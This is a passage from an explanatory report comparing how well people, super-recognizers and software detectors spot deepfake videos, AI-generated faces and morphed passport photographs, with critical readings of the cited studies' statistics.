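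In the second experiment, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. They averaged 63%, with an AUC of 0.67, while two video detectors scored 49% and 39%. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues deliberately avoided detectors trained on the challenge's videos, so the experiment was a good test of older software on new material but a poor test of the best software available.

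*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested 200 people and 95 detectors, the most detectors of any comparison. The work began when a US judge asked the researchers to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. Detectors misclassified the results, and the researchers wondered whether the shaky outdoor footage was to blame. They then ran the test with two collections of 1,000 videos each. One was a sample from DF40, a standard set of YouTube footage in which people mostly face the camera. For the other, CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves doing everyday things at home, such as drinking from a mug, and the researchers used a publicly available program to swap their faces.

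With the cut-off at 0.5, people had a mean accuracy of 74.3% on DF40, compared with 61.0% for detectors. On the home videos, people averaged 78.4% and detectors 53.7%. The choice of cut-off does not fully explain the gap on the home videos, because people also had a higher AUC (0.846 versus 0.583), which does not depend on a cut-off.

It isn't clear why people did slightly better on the rougher footage. The two collections contained different kinds of fake, and one of the five face-swapping models used for the home videos was older and low-quality. The detectors may have had trouble finding usable faces in the home videos. When Postiglione and colleagues measured picture quality, their software found no usable face in 221 of the 1,000 home videos, compared with three of the 1,000 videos from DF40.

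### Why the results disagree

| Study | Material | How the detectors related to it | People | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | 50 videos | Contest winner, on the contest's own videos | 66% | 80% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | 40 celebrity videos | Trained on the same collection | 65.6% | 87.5–97.5% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Generated still faces | Chosen for this type of generator | 49% | 79% and 97% |
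| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 70 videos | Trained on other collections | 63% | 39% and 49% |
| Postiglione and colleagues | DF40 videos | A third trained on DF40 | 74.3% | 61.0% on average |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Home videos | Trained on other collections | 78.4% | 53.7% on average |

Whether detectors outperformed people depended mostly on training. Detectors did better when they had been trained on the same collection, or when researchers chose them because they were known to work on that type of generator. They did worse when the material was new. People had no such advantage or handicap in any of these studies, and their accuracy on video varied much less, from about 63% to 78%.

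The detectors averaged only 61% on DF40, although a third of them had trained on it. This is less of an exception than it seems, because the average covers 95 detectors, including many that nobody would choose for the job. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so the best must have scored far above 61%. On the home videos, the standard deviation was only four points, and even a detector two standard deviations above the average would have scored about 62%. Choosing a better detector from the 95 would therefore not have closed the gap with people, though one trained on similar home videos might have.

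The gap between people and software also depends on which fakes are tested, especially for still faces. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues removed generated images with visible artefacts before the test. This took away the evidence that people use but left the statistical traces that software uses, so the 48-point gap applies only to faces that had passed a visual check.

Poor footage does not consistently favour people or detectors. Postiglione and colleagues found that image noise and colour balance affected detectors more than people. Larger faces helped both, raising human accuracy on DF40 from about 67% to 87% and detector accuracy from 61% to 69%. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, however, the detector was right on 10 of the 14 grainy, blurry or dark videos, while the paid participants' pooled answers were right on eight.

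The cut-off explains some of the detectors' errors, such as the seven videos that Groh's detector scored at exactly 50%, but not all of them. The better of the two video detectors in the Florida experiment flagged 83% of the fakes and 86% of the real videos, a d′ of about −0.1. Moving the cut-off would have cleared more of the real videos, but probably about as many fakes too. The students had a d′ of about 0.7 on the same videos.

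### Combining people and detectors

If people and detectors make different mistakes, combining their answers can beat both, provided there is a way to tell whom to believe. Two judges who answer only yes or no gain nothing by voting, because a vote cannot settle their disagreements. One way to choose between them is by confidence. Suppose a detector classifies 80 of 100 videos correctly, and a viewer 70. The detector is right on 57 of the 60 videos to which it gives a clear score, but on only 23 of the 40 to which it gives a middling score. The combination uses the detector's answer for the 60 and the viewer's for the 40, and it beats both if the viewer is right on more than 23 of those 40.

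| | 60 videos with clear scores | 40 videos with middling scores | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Viewer whose errors are unrelated to the detector's | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Detector combined with this viewer | 57 | 28 | 85 |
| Viewer who finds the same videos hard | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Detector combined with this viewer | 57 | 22 | 79 |

Both viewers are equally accurate, but one raises the total to 85 and the other lowers it to 79. Whether a specialist would help therefore depends on how well they do on the files the detector often gets wrong, which their overall score doesn't show.

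The method also fails if the detector is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. In the experiments by Postiglione and colleagues, detectors judging home videos had an average confidence of 0.815 when they were right and 0.798 when they were wrong. For people, the averages were 0.901 and 0.767. On such material, the viewer's confidence would be a better guide than the detector's.

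To combine human and machine judgment, Groh and colleagues showed people the detector's answer and let them reconsider their own. Paid participants changed their confidence in 24% of trials, and their accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. The detector alone scored 80%, so they would have been more accurate if they had always copied its answer.

People shown the detector's answer could not have known when to copy it. Seeing the answer improved their scores by an average of 10.4% on the 40 videos that the detector got right, but lowered them by 2.7% on the ten that it got wrong or scored at 50%. The largest drops were on the political fakes, where the detector was both wrong and confident. Correct answers fell from 56% to 34% on the fake of Kim Jong-un and from 70% to 55% on the fake of Putin.

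The average of many people's answers, revised with access to the model, had a better balance of hits and false alarms than the detector at every cut-off. Groh and colleagues write that people with access to the model were more accurate than either alone, but this isn't true of the typical individual. An organisation that wanted this benefit would need a panel of people to judge each video.

Postiglione and colleagues combined the viewers' and detectors' judgements mathematically, so nobody had to decide how far to trust the software. They averaged the viewers' ratings of each video, giving more weight to people who had done well on the other videos. They did the same with the detectors' ratings, then averaged the two results.

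| | DF40 accuracy | Home video accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual viewer | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average individual detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Pooled viewers | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Pooled detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Pooled viewers and detectors | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Adding the detectors raised the pooled viewers' accuracy by about five percentage points on DF40 but made no real difference on the home videos. In both cases, the largest gain came from pooling viewers with each other. Each video had about six viewers. If six people are each right 74.3% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote, with ties decided by a coin toss, is right about 89% of the time. If each is right 78.4% of the time, the vote is right about 93% of the time. The observed results almost match these figures, although the actual method also used confidence and weights, which should have helped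 a little.

The pooled judgments of ordinary viewers are therefore an important comparison for specialists. A super-recognizer who scores 85% on a collection like DF40 would easily beat the average viewer but do worse than six ordinary people whose judgments were pooled.

Postiglione and colleagues put more emphasis on confident errors, which they define as scores more than 0.7 away from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual viewers made such errors on 17% to 19% of videos, pooled viewers on 1% to 2%, and the combination of people and detectors on none. Averaging accounts for part of that last improvement. If the viewers give a fake a score of 0.2 and the detectors give it 0.5, the average is 0.35, which is still wrong, but the error has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.65 and no longer counts as confident. A low rate of confident errors also does not imply accuracy, since the pooled detectors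 were wrong on 39% of the home videos but confidently wrong on only 0.9%.

Avoiding confident mistakes is still useful if an organisation sends uncertain cases for further checks, but not if it acts on whichever answer scores above 0.5.

It is also unclear how much the errors of people and detectors differ. Postiglione and colleagues found no video on which the pooled viewers and the pooled detectors were both confidently wrong, and they describe the errors as statistically independent. But on DF40, the viewers were confidently wrong on only 19 of 1,000 videos and the detectors on one. With so few errors, there would almost certainly be no overlap even if people and detectors had a moderate tendency to fail on the same videos.

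Other results point to some overlap in the mistakes people and detectors make. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) found that people and a model that analysed facial movement agreed more often than chance on 40 test videos, with a correlation of 0.33. Two judges who are often right will agree fairly often anyway, so this is weak evidence of shared mistakes. Groh and colleagues measured the overlap more directly. Of their 50 videos, only the viewers' pooled judgment was right on eight, only the detector was right on between five and twelve, and both were wrong on two. One of these two was extremely blurry, and in the other, light glared off the actress's glasses.

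## Super-recognizers and AI-generated still faces

Super-recognizers detect AI-generated portraits better than other people do, but the advantage is small. In one experiment they were right about 57% of the time and motivated controls about 51%. In another, which used a different generator, super-recognizers performed at chance until they had five minutes of training, and controls did worse than chance.

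### How researchers select super-recognizers

*Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* (BBC Science Focus) puts super-recognizers at 1–2% of the population. Any such figure depends on the tests and cut-off used, and *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about what makes someone a super-recognizer and how to identify one.

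For *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) invited super-recognizers from a University of Greenwich volunteer database who had already taken three or four standard tests. In the extended Cambridge Face Memory Test, participants study unfamiliar faces and then pick them out from among others, over 102 trials that vary the lighting, pose and image quality. The Adult Face Memory Test also measures memory for faces. In the Glasgow and Kent tests, participants judge whether two photographs show the same person. To qualify, volunteers had to score at least two standard deviations above the mean on three tests, and at least 1.5 above it on the fourth if they had taken it. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people score at least two standard deviations above the mean on any one test.

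One group of super-recognizers chosen this way averaged 96.8 out of 102 on the Cambridge test, compared with 75.0 for controls from the same database. On the Glasgow test they averaged 39.8 out of 40, so it was too easy to show differences among them. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that current guidelines advise against using that test to select super-recognizers.

Stantić, Pounder and colleagues point out in *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures* that the usual tests mix several skills. They used a newer test to measure face perception, face memory and face matching separately, and super-recognizers did better at all three. Only perception seems directly useful for judging a generated portrait, because the viewer doesn't have to remember the face or compare it with another. None of the four selection tests contains fakes, so selection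 itself did not create the advantage.

### StyleGAN3 faces, with and without training

Gray and colleagues tested 283 super-recognizers and 381 controls on 80 photographs from Flickr and 80 faces made by StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network. Some participants saw one face at a time, for up to ten seconds, and answered "real" or "not real". Others saw a photograph beside a generated face and picked the generated one. Each task had a trained group and an untrained group.

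The untrained versions had two control groups. One consisted of paid participants from Prolific, an online recruitment service, whose face recognition nobody had tested. The other consisted of unpaid volunteers from the Greenwich database with roughly average test scores. Only the Prolific controls took part in the trained versions.

| Group | Training | Fakes called fake, single faces | d′, single faces | Correct on pairs |
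|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers | None | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Prolific controls | None | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Database controls | None | 30% | −0.47 | 42% |
| Super-recognizers | Five minutes | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |
| Prolific controls | Five minutes | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |

Some press reports, including PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025), present the 41% as an accuracy rate, and Gray and colleagues themselves label it "synthetic face detection accuracy". It is a hit rate, the share of generated faces that untrained super-recognizers called fake. They also called about 40% of the photographs fake, so they were right about half the time overall. The controls did worse. Their hit rates and d′ imply that they called nearly half of the photographs fake but less than a third of the generated faces, for an accuracy of just over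 40%. This pattern is called AI hyperrealism, and the super-recognizers as a group did not show it.

When faces were shown in pairs, the untrained super-recognizers' accuracy of 54% was not significantly above chance either (p = 0.08). The controls scored 42%, which is below chance. A reluctance to say "fake" can't explain their score, because it has no effect on pairs, so they were misreading the faces.

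The untrained super-recognizers had an average d′ of almost zero, but their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, about one super-recognizer in five had a d′ above 0.5, compared with about one in ten of the database controls. An employer hiring people to check portraits would therefore do better to test candidates on generated faces than to rely on face recognition scores alone.

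In the training, participants saw six generated faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline. They then judged ten practice faces, learning after each whether they were right, and looked at the flawed examples again.

Training raised the super-recognizers' sensitivity (d′) from 0.02 to 0.74, but their hit rate also rose partly because their bias changed. Untrained participants in every group tended to answer "real", while trained participants had almost no bias. If training had removed the bias without improving sensitivity, the super-recognizers' hit rate would still have risen from 41% to about 51%. The other 13 percentage points reflect that they got better at telling real and AI-generated faces apart.

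The published d′ of −0.07 for trained controls is probably a misprint for +0.07, though with either value the controls performed at about chance. Their 51% hit rate, the reported effect size for the gap between the groups (1.25) and the reported analysis of variance each fit a positive value but not a negative one.

It is less clear how much of the trained super-recognizers' lead comes from ability. They typically spent 4.3 seconds on each single face, compared with 3.0 seconds for the Prolific controls, and controls who took longer did somewhat better (correlation 0.32). The super-recognizers may also have been more motivated than these controls, who were paid £3.50. The untrained versions are better evidence of ability, because the database controls were also volunteers and took about as long as the super-recognizers, but still did worse.

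Attention checks excluded 27 of 90 super-recognizers from the untrained single-face test, compared with 13 of 75 database controls. This might have left an especially careful group of super-recognizers. But in the untrained pairs test, only four of 73 super-recognizers failed the checks, and the group's advantage over database controls was 0.71 standard deviations in both tests. The exclusions therefore probably don't explain the advantage.

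Training improved detection of most of the generated faces, though less clearly when they were shown in pairs. Among super-recognizers judging single faces, hit rates rose by more than ten percentage points on 55 of the 80 fakes and fell on three. On pairs, where a change of bias can't help, accuracy rose by more than ten points on 40 of the 80 and fell on 20. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that the training works only if the images contain visible flaws, and they did not test whether the improvement lasted.

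### StyleGAN2 faces and pooled judgements

Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true* (2026), tested 36 super-recognizers and 89 motivated controls with above-average face recognition. According to Dolan, in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (2026), participants judged 200 faces one at a time and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Half were photographs of white men and women, and half were StyleGAN2 faces matched to the photographs for gender, posture and expression. The researchers had removed images with obvious flaws.

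Super-recognizers averaged 57.3% and controls 50.7%, a gap of about seven percentage points. Dunn and colleagues also report a 15-point advantage over a more typical sample, which implies that this sample scored about 42%, much like the untrained controls in the StyleGAN3 experiment. Crediting the whole 15 points to exceptional face recognition would be misleading, because more than half of the advantage disappeared when the comparison group was motivated and fairly good with faces.

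The seven-point gap is just over half a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.55), so the two groups' scores overlap considerably. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen super-recognizer would outscore a randomly chosen control only about 65% of the time. About 26 of the 89 controls would score above the super-recognizers' average, compared with 18 of the 36 super-recognizers, so most of the people above that average would be controls.

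Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, confirms that some controls beat super-recognizers and quotes Dunn's suggestion that there may be "super-AI-face-detectors" with a separate talent. The overall spread of scores seems too wide to be luck, though luck alone would produce a few high scorers in a group of 89. Guessing on 200 faces gives a standard deviation of only about 3.5 percentage points, while the published effect size implies one of about 12. People evidently differ a good deal in how they judge these faces, and face recognition ability only partly explains why.

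Dunn and colleagues also simulated panels by combining several people's answers to each face. According to Dolan, pooling the answers of eight super-recognizers significantly improved accuracy, while pooling those of eight controls made no difference. The difference in individual accuracy could produce this result by itself, even if super-recognizers have no complementary insights that other people lack. If eight people each have a 57.3% chance of being right about any given face and their errors are independent, a majority vote, with ties decided by a coin toss, is right about 66% of the time. If each person's chance is 50.7%, which is barely better than guessing, the vote is right about 52% of the time.

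Some faces fool nearly everyone, which limits what a panel can gain. The effect of pooling judgments also depends on the images. Gray and colleagues cite an experiment in which pooling helped ordinary people detect generated faces. Panels of about six ordinary viewers also did very well on the face-swap videos described earlier.

Super-recognizers were more often right when they felt sure, while controls' confidence had no relation to their accuracy. An organisation could use super-recognizers' confidence to decide which of their judgements to check further. This link may not be unique to super-recognizers, though, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when people are guessing. Ivory and colleagues found that ordinary participants, who were right about 65% of the time on a different set of faces, were also more confident when they were right.

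Gilbert infers from the super-recognizers' modest scores that people can't easily learn to detect AI faces. The experiment didn't test training, and the results for StyleGAN3 suggest otherwise, at least for images that still contain flaws. Gilbert may be right about faces that have been through a careful visual check, such as those used by Dunn and colleagues.

### Face-space and averageness

Psychologists often use a model called face-space to describe how people perceive faces. Each dimension is a way faces vary, such as nose width or the distance between the eyes, and each face is a point. The average face lies at the centre, with distinctive faces farther out.

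Most people are close to average on any one feature, but very few are on all of them. If half the population fell in the middle range on each of ten unrelated features, only about one person in a thousand would be in the middle range on all ten. A face near the centre of face-space therefore looks typical even though such faces are rare.

Generative adversarial networks tend to produce these faces. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, explain that a network learns most about the kinds of faces that are common in its training data, so it renders them more convincingly than unusual ones. Many users also apply the "truncation trick", which trades variety for quality. The generator starts from a list of numbers, w, that determines what the face will look like. Truncation moves w towards the average list, w̄:

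w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.7, every face moves 30% of the way towards the average, which reduces glitches but also makes the face less distinctive.

The British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* links StyleGAN2's especially convincing white faces to its training on mainly white faces. Dunn and colleagues used only white faces, so a cue that worked in their experiment may be weaker for other groups. In the StyleGAN3 experiment, participants tended to detect non-white fake faces better than white ones.

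Dunn and colleagues measured averageness using neural networks designed to identify people. These networks place similar faces close together, with more average faces nearer the centre. The generated faces were nearer the centre than the photographs. The closer a face was to the centre, the more likely super-recognizers were to call it AI-generated, but this was not true of controls. According to Dolan, controls instead tended to assume that older-looking faces were real, which often misled them. Dunn and colleagues conclude that super-recognizers correctly interpret excessive averageness as a sign that a face is artificial.

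### Do super-recognizers use averageness?

The correlation could also arise because generated faces are more central on average, so anyone who can detect them by any means will call central faces fake more often than the others. Suppose 60 of 100 generated faces and 40 of 100 photographs lie near the centre. An observer who looks only at skin texture calls 57% of the generated faces and 43% of the photographs fake, wherever they lie in face-space. That observer will call 51.4% of the central faces fake and 48.6% of the others, without using averageness. An observer who is guessing will show no such difference. Super-recognizers and controls could therefore show different correlations merely because one group was more accurate.

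A better test would look at the photographs separately. People who treat averageness as a warning sign should wrongly reject real faces that are unusually average. Better still, researchers could edit the same face to make it more or less average and see whether super-recognizers change their answers.

Ivory and Nightingale tested averageness on a larger set of 400 photographs, 400 faces from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. They located 478 points on each face, aligned the faces for position, size and rotation, and measured how far each was from the average real face of the same gender and race. Generated faces were more average by roughly half a standard deviation. But averageness did not predict how accurately people had classified the faces in any of the 24 combinations of source, gender and race. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that super-recognizers may be using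 some other cue and mistaking it for averageness.

That doesn't refute the claim about super-recognizers, because the people who had classified these 1,200 faces were not selected for their skill at recognising faces, and Dunn and colleagues also found no effect of averageness in their controls. The two measures also differ, since the 478 points describe the shape of a face but not its skin, hair or lighting, while a network that recognises identity can respond to more of the picture. The results do show that a face can be average in shape without looking average to people.

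*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026) reports that participants remembered generated faces better than real ones. Average faces should be harder to remember, because people confuse them with similar ones, so this result is a further difficulty for the idea that generated faces look average. Generated faces may have features that make them stand out, or how average they look may depend heavily on the generator.

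Gray and colleagues trained people to look for visible flaws. If super-recognizers already did this, they should have gained less from the training than controls, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as separate evidence that super-recognizers rely on other features of the face.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that the gains were equal. On single faces, d′ rose by 0.71 for super-recognizers and 0.56 for controls, if the minus sign discussed above is a misprint. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so super-recognizers could have gained considerably more than controls but are unlikely to have gained much less. This counts against the prediction that they would gain less.

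The prediction is the weak point, because super-recognizers could use flaws both before and after training and still gain as much as controls. Someone with a good eye for detail may never have thought to check whether a tooth sits in the middle of the mouth, and may benefit more than other people from the suggestion. We would also expect equal gains if the super-recognizers' initial advantage was only that they were not fooled by how typical the faces looked. Gray and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, noting that the super-recognizers tested by Dunn and colleagues relied less on how familiar or memorable a face seemed. Untrained super-recognizers were guessing on StyleGAN3 faces, so they are very unlikely to have had a reliable cue of any sort.

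### Face recognition or general visual ability?

The advantage may not come from skill with faces in particular. *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025) tested 250 people on 75 pairs, each with one photograph and one StyleGAN face. Participants saw each pair for about 1.5 seconds and picked the real one. They also took two tests of face recognition and two of remembering or matching unfamiliar computer-made objects.

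Scores on the generated faces had a correlation of 0.20 with face recognition and 0.22 with object recognition, so each ability explained 4% to 5% of the variation in scores. With a correlation of 0.20, a person 2.5 standard deviations above average in face recognition would be expected to be only half a standard deviation above average at detecting generated faces. That is close to the 0.55 that Dunn and colleagues found and a little below the 0.71 that Gray and colleagues found against database controls. The small advantage of super-recognizers is therefore roughly what the weak relation in the general population would predict.

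Chow and colleagues then used a statistical model that estimates each ability from what several tests have in common, which reduces the effect of measurement error. Only object recognition predicted detection in this model. Face recognition seemed to help because people who are good with faces also tend to be good with objects. But the two abilities correlated at 0.81 in the model, so their effects are hard to separate, and a simpler analysis gave some support to both. In a second experiment with another 250 people, object recognition again predicted detection, and general intelligence did not.

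No one has yet compared super-recognizers with people who are equally exceptional at recognising objects. If Chow and colleagues are right, the second group should do at least as well. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that super-recognizers also outperform other people on some tasks that don't involve faces.

The ability to detect these faces is fairly stable, whatever its source. When 100 of the participants repeated the test a week later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.70. An agency could therefore use a short test of generated faces to find good detectors, including people with ordinary face recognition.

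### Comparisons with software and newer generators

Both experiments compared super-recognizers only with other people. No detector results for the same images are known, so neither experiment supports the claim that super-recognizers outperform machines. Gray and colleagues say that trained super-recognizers could interpret a detector's output, but that this possibility is unexplored.

Indirect comparisons favour software by a wide margin. In the University of Florida experiment described earlier, a convolutional network correctly classified about 97% of StyleGAN2 faces and photographs. Dunn's super-recognizers scored 57.3% on other images from the same generator. The photographs and the screening differed, but the network's accuracy would have to fall by about 40 percentage points to match the super-recognizers' score.

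Even a general-purpose chatbot did well on older generated faces. Chow and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4o the 60 pairs in the second version of their test, and it chose correctly on 56 (93%). People averaged 64.6% when they saw each pair for 1.5 seconds and 73% with no time limit. The top tenth of participants in object recognition averaged 66.8% with the 1.5-second limit. The photographs came from a public collection, and some may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which would make the test easier for it.

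StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 are older generators, from 2020 and 2021. No known test has examined super-recognizers on faces from diffusion models or from any generator released in 2026. Gray and colleagues attribute the poorer performance in their experiment to StyleGAN3's more realistic output. That may be part of the reason, but the two experiments also used different photographs, participants and methods of choosing images.

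Faces from newer generators are not necessarily harder to detect. Ivory and colleagues showed 172 ordinary people 20 photographs and 20 faces generated by Adobe Firefly, for 2.75 seconds each. Participants were right 65.5% of the time, with a d′ of 0.85. Trained super-recognizers achieved a lower d′ of 0.74 on StyleGAN3 faces, so the choice of generator can affect detection more than the choice of observer.

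Averageness may also be a poor guide to spotting diffusion images. Participants rated the Firefly faces as slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd than the real ones, although Ivory and Nightingale measured Firefly faces and found them more average in shape. A super-recognizer who rejected faces for looking too typical might do no better than other people on such images, and could do worse. Smooth skin was a more useful sign, since participants who reported relying on it more were more accurate.

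Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, used images even less like polished portraits: poor-quality webcam photographs and faces that ChatGPT-4o generated in a similar style. The results suggest that the averageness of white AI faces does not fully explain why people mistake generated faces for real ones. If so, the cue that Dunn and colleagues attribute to super-recognizers may be of little use for images unlike the portraits in their study.

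## Super-recognizers on deepfake video and altered identity photographs

Super-recognizers are better than other people at spotting AI-generated portraits, but an experiment that included Berlin police officers did not clearly show the same advantage with deepfake videos. Super-recognizers did detect altered passport photographs better than other people when they could compare each picture with a genuine photograph of the same person. An algorithm beat the average participant on the passport test, but that average included both super-recognizers and other people.

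### Deepfake videos

Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024) reused the paired and single-video tests from Groh's earlier experiment, including the clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The super-recognizers had qualified on three laboratory tests. According to Biometric Update's *Super recognizers can't help with deepfakes but deepfakes can help with algorithms*, these tests involve grouping photographs by identity, matching people to pictures taken years earlier, and recognising faces learned from several angles.

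| | Paired videos | Single videos |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers | 106 | 68 |
| Other participants | 87 | 64 |
| Super-recognizers' estimated lead, in percentage points | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.3 to 3.5 | 0.1 to 5.2 |
| p | 0.317 | 0.046 |

(The leads and intervals are conversions of the published regression estimates, with the officers' average scores of about 80% on pairs and 76% on single videos as the baseline.)

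Ramon and colleagues concluded that the groups did not differ. This is fairly convincing for the paired videos, where the interval allows super-recognizers a lead of at most about 3.5 points, or a third of the standard deviation among the officers. By contrast, on pairs of still faces, untrained super-recognizers had beaten database controls by 12 points, or 0.71 standard deviations.

The single-video result is much less clear. Its p value of 0.046 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but Ramon and colleagues used 0.001 because they were making many comparisons. The stricter threshold protects against false positives but makes real differences easier to miss. Given the published standard error, super-recognizers would have needed a lead of about 4.5 points, or 0.55 standard deviations, to pass. Dunn and colleagues found an advantage of exactly that size on still faces, so an equally large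 advantage here would have had only an even chance of counting as significant.

An equivalence test would have been more informative. In such a test, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything that large. Ramon and colleagues acknowledge that this has yet to be done. If that threshold were half a standard deviation, the paired result would pass but the single-video result would fail. The Biometric Update article's title, that super-recognizers can't help with deepfakes, therefore goes beyond the evidence.

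The 2.8-point lead may still be due to chance, because anyone who makes dozens of comparisons should expect a few p values near 0.05 by luck. Practice could also have contributed, since super-recognizers could watch all 56 videos, while some of the controls came from the earlier experiment and saw at most 45.

The controls may also have been unusually good. Ramon and colleagues' control group combined people from the earlier experiment with Berlin officers who were not super-recognizers. Of the 89 officers who took the paired test, no more than 18 were super-recognizers. If the published totals cover everyone in the analysis, at least 71 of the 87 controls were officers who had already taken a demanding police test of face recognition. In Dunn's study, super-recognizers' advantage over motivated controls was less than half their advantage over typical people, and keen police officers might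 narrow it as much.

Ramon and colleagues also checked whether officers with better face skills, as measured by the five-part police test beSure, which uses real police material, detected more fakes. The rank correlation was 0.12 for paired videos (89 officers, 95% confidence interval about −0.09 to 0.32) and −0.03 for single videos (65 officers, about −0.27 to 0.22). Both intervals include 0.20, the weak correlation that Chow and colleagues found between face recognition and detecting generated portraits. The officers' results rule out a strong relation but are consistent with either a weak one or none.

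Ramon and colleagues also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that can find curved or irregular relations. Its predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every officer. With so few officers, this method would probably have missed a weak relation too.

### Does motion remove the advantage?

Ramon and colleagues suggest that motion may have reduced super-recognizers' advantage over other people. Super-recognizers excel with still photographs, but a video can also contain a flickering jaw or an oddly timed blink, which people can notice without any special skill with faces. Consistent with this, ordinary people's accuracy in research reviewed by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues ranged from chance to 65% on still faces and from 58% to 89% on video.

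However, the still faces in that research were typically generated from scratch, while the videos mostly showed real people with altered faces. There is no obvious reason for a face-swap to look unusually average, so the cue that Dunn and colleagues think super-recognizers use may be missing. Researchers could test the motion explanation by showing the same participants single frames from the same videos. If super-recognizers did better than controls on the frames but not on the clips, motion would be the likely reason.

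Skill at matching faces was also of little use in the paired test. A super-recognizer might notice that the two videos show slightly different faces, but that difference doesn't indicate which face is the original.

The age of the videos also limits the findings, because the contest ended in 2020. Ramon and colleagues think that people with strong face skills might have more of an advantage on fakes from newer tools. That could happen if newer fakes lacked the crude faults that anyone can see but still had subtle errors in the face. If they had no visible errors, super-recognizers would have to guess like everyone else.

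### Judging one photograph or comparing two

Passport office staff often have only the photograph that the applicant sent in, and they have to decide whether it looks altered. Researchers call this single-image detection. Border officers can compare the passport photograph with the traveller or with a picture that the gate has just taken. This is called differential detection, and it is much closer to the face matching that super-recognizers are good at.

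Suppose an applicant submits a photograph that blends his own face evenly with an accomplice's. Seen alone, it looks like a photograph of a stranger. Ngan and Grother point out that people easily recognise a morph of two celebrities because they know both faces. A trusted photograph of the applicant gives an officer a little of that knowledge. If the morph's eyes are slightly too close together or its jaw is too square by comparison, the officer can consider whether age, weight or lighting could explain the difference.

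Face recognition software does something similar with numbers. It converts each face into an embedding that changes little between photographs of one person. If the applicant's embedding is a and the accomplice's is b, an even morph lies roughly halfway between them, so its difference from the applicant's genuine photograph is

(a + b)/2 − a = (b − a)/2

That is half the difference between the two people. It is harder to notice than a complete impostor, but it is present whether or not the forger left smudges around the iris. Retouching involves no second person, so comparing identities helps much less.

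The benefit of a second photograph is clearest in detection software. According to NIST, single-image detectors can catch up to 100% of morphs, with 1% false detections, if they have trained on output from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall well below 40%. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils Guidelines to Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts* gives a range of 72% to 90% for detectors that compare two images. Ngan and Grother attribute this consistency to the detectors' use of identity rather than the marks left by a particular program.

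Having a trusted photograph for comparison also helps people, but less than it helps machines. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested border guards, passport staff, document examiners and other professionals from more than 40 countries. Their average accuracy was 59.0% on single images and 64.1% with a trusted photograph. Specialists in face comparison did better than the other professionals, at 64.6% and 72.6% respectively.

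The two tests used different photographs, so the five-point improvement doesn't precisely measure what the reference photograph added. But participants took the two-image test first, and any practice it gave them should have helped on the single images. They clearly learned during that first test, as their average accuracy rose from 57.5% in the first 100 pairs to 69.5% in the last 100, although they could see their running score.

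Longer training in face comparison made no significant difference in the two-image test. Natural ability could therefore be a reason for the specialists' lead, but Godage and colleagues did not separately analyse the 23 participants who were super-recognizers. They also tested two programs on the photograph pairs. One was right about 98% of the time, and the other scored 50% because it flagged every picture.

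Super-recognizers' skill at matching faces is well established. Besides the results of Stantić and colleagues, Davis (2021), in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, found that 317 super-recognizers beat controls when the faces were side by side. In an experiment reported by Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, people who were good at noticing that two similar faces belonged to different people also detected more morphs, but skill at confirming that two photographs showed the same person made no difference. The researchers measured each skill with only seven pairs, so the contrast is tentative, but it makes sense because a morph is in effect a picture of a close lookalike.

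Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that Mei Ngan showed a 2026 workshop that leading face recognition programs had become much more accurate over seven years but hardly any less vulnerable to morphs. The programs have to tolerate the changes that age and lighting make to a person's face, and a morph may fall within that tolerance. NIST hopes that work on telling twins apart will also solve the morphing problem.

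### Super-recognizers and altered passport photographs

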